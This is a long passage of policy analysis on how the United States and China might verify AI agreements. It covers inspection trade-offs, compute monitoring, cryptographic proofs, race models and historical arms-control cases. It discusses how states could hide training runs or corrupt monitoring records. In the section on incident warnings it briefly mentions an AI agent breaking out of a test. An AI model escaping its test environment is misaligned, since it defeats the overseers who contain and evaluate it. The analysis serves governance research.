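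Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, so the total value is 10, and that an attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten. B can expect 8 if it arms and 4 if the deal collapses, so its temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.26. The deal saves the two countries 0.53, the average cost of B's attempts to arm. B will comply if A has at least about a 50 per cent chance of detecting each failed attempt, and A will comply if it expects no more than about 5.7 from a conflict.

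| Monitoring | Chance of detecting a failed attempt | What A expects from a conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 0.3 | 5.0 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Limited inspection | 0.6 | 5.3 | Deal |
| Unlimited inspection | 0.9 | 6.0 | No deal, because A would use what its inspectors learned |

In the model, if inspectors learned nothing that helped A in a conflict, some imperfect level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempted B was to cheat. Agreement fails because inspectors also learn things that would help A in a conflict.

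Trust still matters in practice. Coe and Vaynman assume that both countries know every number in the game, but a real government has to guess how much a rival's inspectors will learn and whether the rival would use it. A suspicious government will guess high, so distrust can prevent a deal that the true numbers would allow.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman compared the model with three historical cases, one of which was Iraq. Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons before the Gulf War of 1991 and had come close to a nuclear bomb, so it could have rearmed quickly. The United States could not monitor it well from outside, and learned about some of its hidden programmes only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. A deal therefore needed inspectors who could go almost anywhere, including Saddam's palaces. They also needed access to the Special Security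 Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam's life.

During the weapons inspections in Iraq, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, the security office or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003.

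The recordings are strong evidence of Saddam's motive. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the two countries would have avoided war without this trade-off, but that is less certain. It assumes that Washington wanted to overthrow Saddam mainly to end his weapons programmes. If it wanted him gone anyway, harmless inspections would not have been enough. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely.

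Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and conscription could rapidly enlarge an army, so limits on either would have required inspection. Allied inspectors had already monitored both in Germany after 1919, so the great powers knew inspection was possible. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material had become. If France learned this, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japan would learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

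CIA analysts wrote in 1951 that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide its forces but would also reveal more American secrets. The superpowers mostly limited only weapons that each could monitor by itself. In the talks on medium-range missiles that began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed in 1987, after Washington had narrowed its demand to one missile factory and found that the neutron sensor Fujimoto and Benz describe could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The Soviet leadership had also come to think that its generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than they were protecting Soviet power.

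Gorbachev's growing confidence in Reagan makes the case harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman measure the trade-off by how serious officials thought it was, and greater trust may have made the same inspections look less dangerous. The sensor clearly helped, but it may not be the only reason the trade-off came to seem mild.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They infer that the trade-off has prevented many agreements. Their cases are important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

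### Missile silos, biotechnology and data centres

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. When a technology is widely used, each visit is more likely to reveal something unrelated to the agreement.

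They classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles: treaties that rely on national intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no treaties |

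Missile silos and biotechnology are at opposite extremes for inspection. A silo has no civilian use and stays in one place. A fermenter, as Daley notes, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it may be in a factory full of trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone" for arms control, and the only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

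Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s, as armies and businesses found more uses for satellites. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, while Washington insisted that the Shuttle was a civilian vehicle but could not prove it. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons made little progress. Relations between the superpowers were the same in both negotiations, so the different results support Vaynman and Volpe. But Vaynman and Volpe rated each technology themselves, and only two technologies were ever in the easiest category, so their table is more useful for identifying obstacles than for predicting outcomes.

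The two accounts also differ on why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 while SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, which were easy to distinguish from space launch sites. Both changes probably helped, and the second has a parallel in AI. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into small groups of chips, with slow connections between the groups. This would make a data centre that runs models for users physically different from one that could train a large model.

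Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They reason that the purpose of a military AI system will be hidden in its source code, and that AI will be part of so many weapons and products that no state will let a rival examine it. Daley's case instead concerns training runs. A large cluster of chips needs so much power, cooling and networking that it is easier to find than a biological laboratory. A compute threshold also covers every large run, so inspectors would not need to decide whether a model was military or civilian.

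But inspectors would still have to distinguish a large training run from other work on a cluster that may also serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies. Daley therefore places data centres between silos and biotechnology, since they are closer to silos in how inspectors would find them but closer to biotechnology in how hard it is to tell what they are being used for.

The trade-off may also differ between the two countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less risky where private companies own the sites and the press already reports on most public affairs, which suggests that China would have more to fear from inspectors than the United States. But if American companies are ahead, their methods are worth more to a rival. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided part of this problem by monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases. An AI agreement could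 leave out military data centres in the same way, but either state could then secretly train a model in one.

### What an inspector learns from one training run

Suppose a Chinese company declares a training run that will use 50,000 chips for three months in a data centre that also serves other customers, including a military research institute. American inspectors need to know only whether the company has described the run truthfully and whether the site is hosting another large, undeclared run. To find out, they might ask for the records in the table, which pairs the kinds of evidence Daley lists with what he thinks a rival could infer from them.

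| Record | Use in checking compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Whether the site has room for an undeclared run | How much computing power China could mobilise in an emergency |
| Connections between chips | Whether the chips could train one model together | Where the bottlenecks are |
| Chip use and power over time | Whether the work matches the declaration | When the company experiments, and how often its equipment fails |
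| Network traffic | Whether undeclared work is entering or leaving | Which other customers use the site, including the military institute |
| The training code and data | Whether the description of the run is true | How the company trains its best models |

The information in the last row would probably be the most damaging to reveal, since a rival could adopt the method. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry. AI companies have more to lose, because the United States and China are competing in large part over the knowledge in their laboratories.

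Even a record that contains no code could help a rival. Kimpson could detect training from the electric current a chip draws, so a meter might replace some access to the code. But the meter would also show when a company stops training. Daley adds that a rival could combine such readings with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and chip purchases to work out when the next model would be ready. The rival could also store the readings and analyse them years later with better AI. The monitored state therefore has to consider what future systems might infer, which nobody can estimate well.

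### How the problems feed each other

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival less sure of its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, a tactic Gallagher documented in the test-ban debates. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the state's fear of spying.

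He adds that better technology can speed this up. In the invented game, limited inspection worked because it kept A's payoff from a conflict at 5.3, below the limit of about 5.7. If AI let A extract more from the same readings and the payoff rose to 5.8, the deal would fail. B could save it by providing less data, but only if the chance of detection stayed above 50 per cent. A demand from A's legislators for an 80 per cent chance would rule that out.

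The loop can also run the other way, since better analysis may let inspectors find cheating with less data. Coe and Vaynman themselves list improved sensors among the things that should make agreements easier. The net effect depends on whether new tools improve the verification of compliance faster than they improve the discovery of secrets. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes research by Vaynman that treats this as an open question for several technologies, including AI. Daley argues from the history of arms control, and no AI agreement exists to test his argument. He does not think the loop makes agreement impossible, but he doubts that better sensors alone would end the loop.

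### Giving inspectors only the answer

His remedy is to design monitoring that reveals whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, a property he calls "filterability". The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, so that it need not trust inspectors to ignore what they see.

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem, because the measurements inspectors need to confirm that a warhead is real could also reveal its design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the measurements and protects the sensitive data inside it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that both sides then have to trust the barrier. The host has to be sure that it does not leak secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has altered it to give false results.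 The proposed improvement removes the digital electronics, so that neither side has to check them for tampering.

Inspectors may compare each warhead with a reference warhead, but they need outside evidence that the reference is genuine. The power sensors tested in 2026 have the same weakness because they depend on an honest recording of permitted work.

Daley reports that recent AI work on minimal disclosure measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He regards this as a demonstration of the method. It does not show that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

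Moving from single tasks to a whole system is hard partly because inspectors can ask repeated questions. Suppose they may ask only whether a run is larger than a size they choose, and they get a yes or no answer. Each answer reveals little, but by halving the remaining range each time, they could measure the run to within about a thousandth of the original range in ten questions. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

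Zero-knowledge proofs also let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) sets out what such a proof of training should guarantee, which is that an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, that a developer who produces one must know a dataset and a model that match, and that the proof reveals nothing else about either. It applies this to XGBoost, a method that builds decision-tree models far smaller than an advanced language model. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes two systems that go further. Kaizen proves that a developer correctly trained a neural network on a particular dataset, and ZKAUDIT lets outsiders check a hidden model and its data for problems such as censorship or copyright infringement.

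These proofs do not protect everything a company wants to hide. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they reveal the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the verifier needs it to check the proof. General-purpose proof systems would also need a great deal of optimisation to handle a computation as large as training a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the approach to large language models. It hides the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but the developer still has to disclose the model's architecture and training objective. The proof covers a claimed result for the model, not how much computation the developer used.

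A chip could also attest only to agreed facts about work it does in a protected area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that nobody can yet verify a workload in detail this way without seeing the customer's code or data, though the technology is getting closer. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes that users be able to inspect each disclosure such a system makes and judge whether it serves its stated purpose. A government could ask for the same right over every report about its data centres, provided it could not change the reports.

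*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install simple monitoring devices and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run private computations. Scher and Thiergart would re-run samples of the declared work there and report only whether the results matched. On-site staff would have little outside contact, and the amount of information leaving the building would be limited. They estimate that this would take one to six years. They also warn that a match may not be conclusive, because it may be impossible to know that the declared training record is the only one that could have produced the model.

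Inspectors could avoid seeing most of the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a traffic recorder that would rely on hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposes a system that states could add to existing data centres. Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

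None of these methods would find a data centre that the inspectors did not know about. A commenter raised this objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online post of Cankaya's draft, and the reply was that the problem is important but outside the proposal's scope. A cryptographic proof can establish that a declared run happened as described, and taps on a building can show that nothing else happened there, but a hostile state can train its model somewhere else. Finding that site takes chip records, intelligence and informants, which do the least to filter out secrets. As Daley points out, no agreed safeguard can control what a rival's intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

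A hostile state could also attack the monitoring equipment, which would sit in its buildings for months. Sending the equipment's data to an international body would protect the secrets only if both sides believed that neither could infiltrate that body. The inspections in Iraq give reason to doubt this, since the inspectors worked for the United Nations.

If these problems were solved, a refusal to accept monitoring would be more informative. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that an institution has no legitimate reason to reject a check that demonstrably reveals nothing it is entitled to hide. The argument is sound only if the refusing state can see for itself that the check is safe. Washington treated Saddam's refusals as a confession when the inspections actually endangered him. It could make the same mistake about China, or China about the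 United States, if either treated an unproven filter as harmless.

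## Which route fits doubts about intentions and doubts about capabilities

The United States and China are each unsure what the other intends to do with its AI and have to guess what the other's unreleased models can do. The measures available to them don't address both doubts equally well.

| Measure | What it reveals about the rival's intentions | What it reveals about the rival's capabilities |
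|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | Whether the rival tells the truth about accidents, once there have been several | What one system did when it went wrong |
| Pledge on military use | Which policy the government will defend in public | Nothing |
| Exchange of testing methods | Which dangers the rival takes seriously | Little about its best models |
| Declared training runs | Whether it keeps a modest promise, if someone checks | How much computing it uses, a rough guide to what the model can do |
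| Inspection of data centres | Whether it will run risks to show that it complies | How many chips it has at declared sites, and how it uses them |
| Shared test results for unreleased models | Little, since a hostile state may want to show off | Where it stands in the race |

Evidence about either intentions or capabilities can go out of date. A change of leader can undo years of reassurance, and a new model can make an estimate of capability useless within months.

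Experts disagree about how dangerous doubts about capabilities are. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work), when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and may misjudge them. She suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that competition leads companies to cut corners, and he thinks speed itself is the danger. Kreps's argument works only if governments behave more safely once they know what their rivals can do.

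### Agreement when a rival becomes harder to read

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that arms control agreements become more likely when a government grows less sure what its rival wants. She compiled data on about 225 such agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes any written agreement that restrains military capabilities or behaviour, from demilitarised zones to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

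By uncertainty she means low confidence about how strongly a rival is tempted to cheat. If a rival can be either strongly or weakly tempted, a government is most uncertain when it thinks the two are equally likely, and fairly sure when it puts the chance of strong temptation at 10 or 90 per cent. Political change inside the rival country, such as a new leader or mass unrest, can move either of these estimates closer to 50 per cent. The government only has to doubt that its old judgement still holds, even if it can't tell whether the new leader is better than the last one.

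Vaynman describes two paths from there. Governments that expected cooperation, and so relied on informal understandings, hedge by writing an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of information. Governments that expected cheating, and so had no agreement, may now risk one, but only with intensive monitoring.

The invented assurance game shows why the paths need different monitoring. A state there lost 20 if exploited without monitoring, and to risk a loss of *L* it had to put the probability of its rival's restraint at *L*/(*L* + 5) or more. A state that is 90 per cent sure of its rival can risk a loss of 45, so it needs no monitoring. If its confidence drops to 70 per cent, it can risk only about 12, and a modest data exchange might give enough warning to cut the loss to that level. A state that gives its rival a 10 per cent chance of complying can risk a loss of only 0.6,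 and hardly any inspection could guarantee a loss that small. If a new leader raises that chance to 40 per cent, the state can risk 3.3, which intensive inspection might achieve but a data exchange would not.

Vaynman thinks doubts on both sides probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Memos written in Moscow in late 1986 had discussed Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in that year's elections. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce.

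Vaynman's account conflicts less than it seems to with the view of Wheeler and colleagues that Gorbachev's trust in Reagan was necessary. A leader who was nearly certain that a rival meant harm, and is now unsure, trusts the rival more than before, even if the leader wouldn't call it trust. The accounts differ in that Wheeler and colleagues think agreement takes evidence that the rival means well, while Vaynman thinks mixed evidence is enough.

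The publisher's description and reviews of Vaynman's book say that she combines statistical analysis with case studies, including India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt. The statistics matter more than the examples, because leaders change so often that many agreements would follow a change of leader by chance. The total of 225 also somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because it includes settlements such as the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of a war imposed on the loser. A defeated country has little choice about whether to take a risk.

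The Indian and Pakistani agreement on nuclear facilities fits the hedging path well. In December 1985 the two countries' leaders announced that neither would attack the other's nuclear plants. Pakistan's ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, died in August 1988, and Benazir Bhutto became prime minister that December. By the end of the month the governments had put the pledge in writing and agreed to exchange lists of their nuclear facilities each year, though nobody checks the lists. Rivals can therefore hedge on one subject while expecting the worst of each other on most others.

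The Moscow Treaty of 2002 fits this pattern less well. It had no verification provisions and followed a change of president in both countries, so in form it looks like hedging, but Alecsandru attributes it to growing trust rather than growing doubt.

### Which path fits Washington and Beijing

The better route depends on the subject. Neither government gains much from an accidental war or from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, and each can reasonably expect the other to agree. On these subjects they have used informal understandings and lightly monitored arrangements, as Vaynman would expect of states that hedge. If she is right, a change of leader in either country would be a good time to write down the understandings on human control. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects new leaders in both countries in the foreseeable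 future, probably before artificial general intelligence arrives.

Each government has reason to expect the other to cheat on limits to AI training, so the only route open to them is one with intensive monitoring. But Vaynman herself, in work with Volpe, places AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. Uncertainty might make Washington and Beijing willing to take a risk without giving them a tolerable way to limit it. A compute threshold is the most likely way around this problem.

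Political change can also end agreements. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president, and a successor to Trump or Xi could likewise leave an AI agreement. A government that signs during a period of political change therefore has reason to choose monitoring that would still be useful if the other side withdrew, such as a record of where its rival's chips were.

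### Whether it helps to know how close the rival is

With inspections and declarations, each country would know more about the other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

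Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader has a capability of 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the model predicts that it will choose a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals the gap between the two capabilities divided by 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives a formula for the same situation that makes the laggard's safety half the leader's.

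| Laggard's capability | What the teams know | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Only their own capability | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.9 | Both capabilities | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.6 | Only their own capability | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.6 | Both capabilities | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0% |

In the close race, disclosure makes the laggard cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.3, because it learns that it is only 0.3 behind and could win by taking more risk. The leader knows this too. If the leader kept its safety at 0.7, its score would be 0.5, and the laggard could beat it with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, compared with 0.35 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.6, where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. When the gap is 0.6, the laggard cannot win at any risk worth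 taking, so the leader can be as careful as it likes.

Governments don't know in advance whether disclosure will reveal a wide gap or a narrow one. If capabilities range from 0 to 1.5, the model gives an average risk of 33 per cent when capabilities are private and 30 per cent when they are public. At an enmity of 1, the figures are 50 and 52 per cent. Disclosure therefore changes the average risk much less than the level of enmity does. The risk is lowest when teams do not know even their own capabilities, but governments cannot aim for that.

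Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so a state with a higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A number they call decisiveness sets how much a lead counts. A state whose score is 0.2 higher has a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when it is 10. In their simulated race, with an enmity of 0.9, disclosure made disaster less likely when decisiveness was below 6 and more likely when it was above 6. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it.

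It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as researchers grow surer of what works, and they give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their findings. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they were spending heavily and in secret. AI developers can predict some gains from adding computing power, which suggests a fairly decisive race, but new methods still surprise them.

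The historical cases in the same paper illustrate how an unverified claim can speed up a race. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Washington built faster. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode is evidence against unchecked declarations about capability, though Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. By contrast, both sides could see the Sputnik launch, which showed Washington that it was close behind and led it to speed up its own programme. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match its four combinations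 of gap and information.

In the basic version of both models, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. But American and Chinese companies can both release dangerous AI systems, whoever is ahead. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, the race became more dangerous, because each state received only part of the benefit of its own care. In their simplest case, with an enmity of 0.9, a state that bears half the responsibility for overall safety chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's safety mattered.

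A shared danger may not slow a race by itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that safety generally rises as states care more about a disaster. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner gains a large advantage, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The results probably differ because states choose how carefully to build in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, while in the 2025 paper they choose whether to delay. A state that delays alone is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so delaying protects it much less than building carefully would in a race it expects to win.

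None of these models lets the players make an agreement. They show how disclosure affects rivals who keep racing, and that effect is a good reason not to disclose capabilities without an accompanying rule.

### Four bargains

Washington and Beijing could make at least four kinds of bargain on AI, and each calls for a different amount of checking.

| Bargain | What cheating gains | What the other side has to see | Route |
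|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of AI incidents | Secrecy about a failure, or cover for an attack | Traces on its own networks | Confidence-building |
| Pledge to keep humans in military decisions | Faster decisions in battle | Who or what gave an order inside a command system | Confidence-building for nuclear launches; neither route yet for other operations |
| Declared training runs | Some months of secret lead | Chips, what they are doing, and hidden sites | Formal verification, starting with the simplest checks |
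| Cap on training | A lead that could last | All of this, plus smaller runs and better methods | Intensive formal verification |

**Incident warnings.** An incident warning addresses doubts about intentions, but only for one event. The receiver already holds part of the evidence, so it doesn't need inspectors. The two governments still need to agree on what counts as an incident. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recommend a common definition, so that each country's monitoring system produces comparable reports. They also recommend reporting standards that specify who shares which details with whom, and how serious an incident has to be to be reported. A warning does disclose a little about capability, because an agent that breaks out of a test has shown what it can do. But one episode is a poor guide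 to who is ahead, so it is unlikely to provoke the corner-cutting in the race models.

A pledge about nuclear launches can rest on shared interest, but a pledge about other military operations would need some way of checking it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI easier to recognise. Members would put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on separate chips or isolated networks, and require the systems to explain their decisions in ways people can follow. The cartel would audit its members and make these standards a condition of receiving military AI or security guarantees. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear technology.

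Vaynman and Volpe set three conditions for this to work. Any secret advantage should be short-lived, it should be too small to eliminate a rival, and the rules should not force companies to reveal private information that weakens them. Even then, a watermark identifies only the systems a state is willing to mark. An army could keep a marked system for inspections and fight with an unmarked one. The proposal also separates military from civilian AI without showing whether a human approved an attack, and human approval is what Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen. It would be more useful as preparation for later limits than as a way to check that pledge.

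**Declared training runs.** This bargain addresses doubts about capability, and the race models suggest how to design it. Listing expected abilities and release dates could show a close laggard exactly how much risk it would need to take, whereas declaring only that a run had passed the compute threshold would reveal much less. Limiting declarations in this way matters most for unreleased models, since Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to keep publicising most breakthroughs for commercial reasons.

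A state could make a false declaration by hiding a training run, or by exaggerating one to discourage its rival. The missile boasts of 1957 show why even this modest rule needs some checking. A chip registry and visits to declared sites would be enough to start with, unless either state thinks a few months of secret work would decide the race.

A cap on training has to overcome both doubts. Each government must believe that its rival would accept staying below the limit, and must be able to detect a run that goes above it. In the invented game, the state that gave its rival a 40 per cent chance of restraint could take the risk only if inspectors removed about five sixths of the loss. Inspectors would come closest to that if they found a secret run while it was still small.

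The weaker country also needs a reason to accept a cap. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact needs no outside enforcer because each party does better inside it. When the rewards of leading are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A close laggard would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has less to fear from refusing. American chip controls make the exchange harder to imagine, because Washington is withholding the technology it could most obviously offer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up, while a very hostile one that is close behind cuts corners on safety.

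Governments do not have to strike these bargains in order of difficulty. A government that wants declared runs in five years has little reason to delay incident warnings until then.

### Testing the tools before the treaty

If agreement depends on political openings that nobody can schedule, governments need monitoring tools ready beforehand. American and Soviet scientists prepared such tools in two very different ways.

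The Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976, with members from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. It designed a worldwide exchange of earthquake recordings and began trials of it in 1984, with no treaty to enforce. Its methods shaped the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. Two decades of technical work therefore produced a good monitoring system, but the ban it was meant for is still not binding.

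The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was much quicker. A 1974 treaty already limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States refused to ratify it because its officials doubted that distant seismographs could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion at the Nevada test site, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each team could compare readings taken beside the explosion with seismic estimates. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping progress on arms control. But the two sides had already agreed on the limit and were measuring one familiar quantity, advantages that AI lacks.

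Bucknall and colleagues consider which areas of AI safety research the United States and China could work on together now. They assess four areas against four risks: making AI in general more capable, helping the rival catch up, exposing secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do harm. They find verification methods and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure or joint evaluation of models. For instance, a way to confirm how much computing a run used does not improve anyone's model, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know.

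Their comparison suggests that the risk of the exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced in November 2026 depends on what the two countries share. Sharing only general procedures would resemble the safer work on protocols. Sharing tests for biological or nuclear dangers would be cooperation on evaluation, and those tests may contain sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of each area, so the area where cooperation would do the least damage may not be the one where it would help most.

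In joint verification work, a partner could hide a flaw in a monitoring device and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find mistakes. That would help with deliberate flaws, but it would also show a cheating government what the sensors miss. Desjardins's complaint about confidence-building also applies to joint work, since a government could keep experts talking for years to avoid a decision.

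Time is the more serious objection. Vaynman and Volpe assume that artificial general intelligence could arrive between 2030 and 2035. A process as slow as the seismic experts' group would finish after that. One as quick as the Joint Verification Experiment could finish in time, but that experiment followed 14 years of argument over a limit the governments had already signed. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to six years for on-site monitoring covers the equipment but not the negotiations. Sensors may also need new tests for each generation of chips.

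Waiting for better relations before starting would use up the time that is left. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, concludes from Vaynman's book that governments should look for openings during rapid change and mistrust, "like today". Technical work can go on alongside the incident channel, and each is worth doing even if the other fails.

An AI version of the 1988 experiment could be fairly small. Each country would train an outdated model in one of its data centres while engineers from the other measured the chips' power use and network traffic with equipment that both had checked. An old model would reveal little about either country's best methods. The two countries would agree beforehand on which ways of disguising the training to try and what result would count as a failure. The visitors could also test whether operators can corrupt the recordings that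 the sensors depend on, the weakness Kimpson found. Finding undeclared data centres would still depend on intelligence agencies and chip records.
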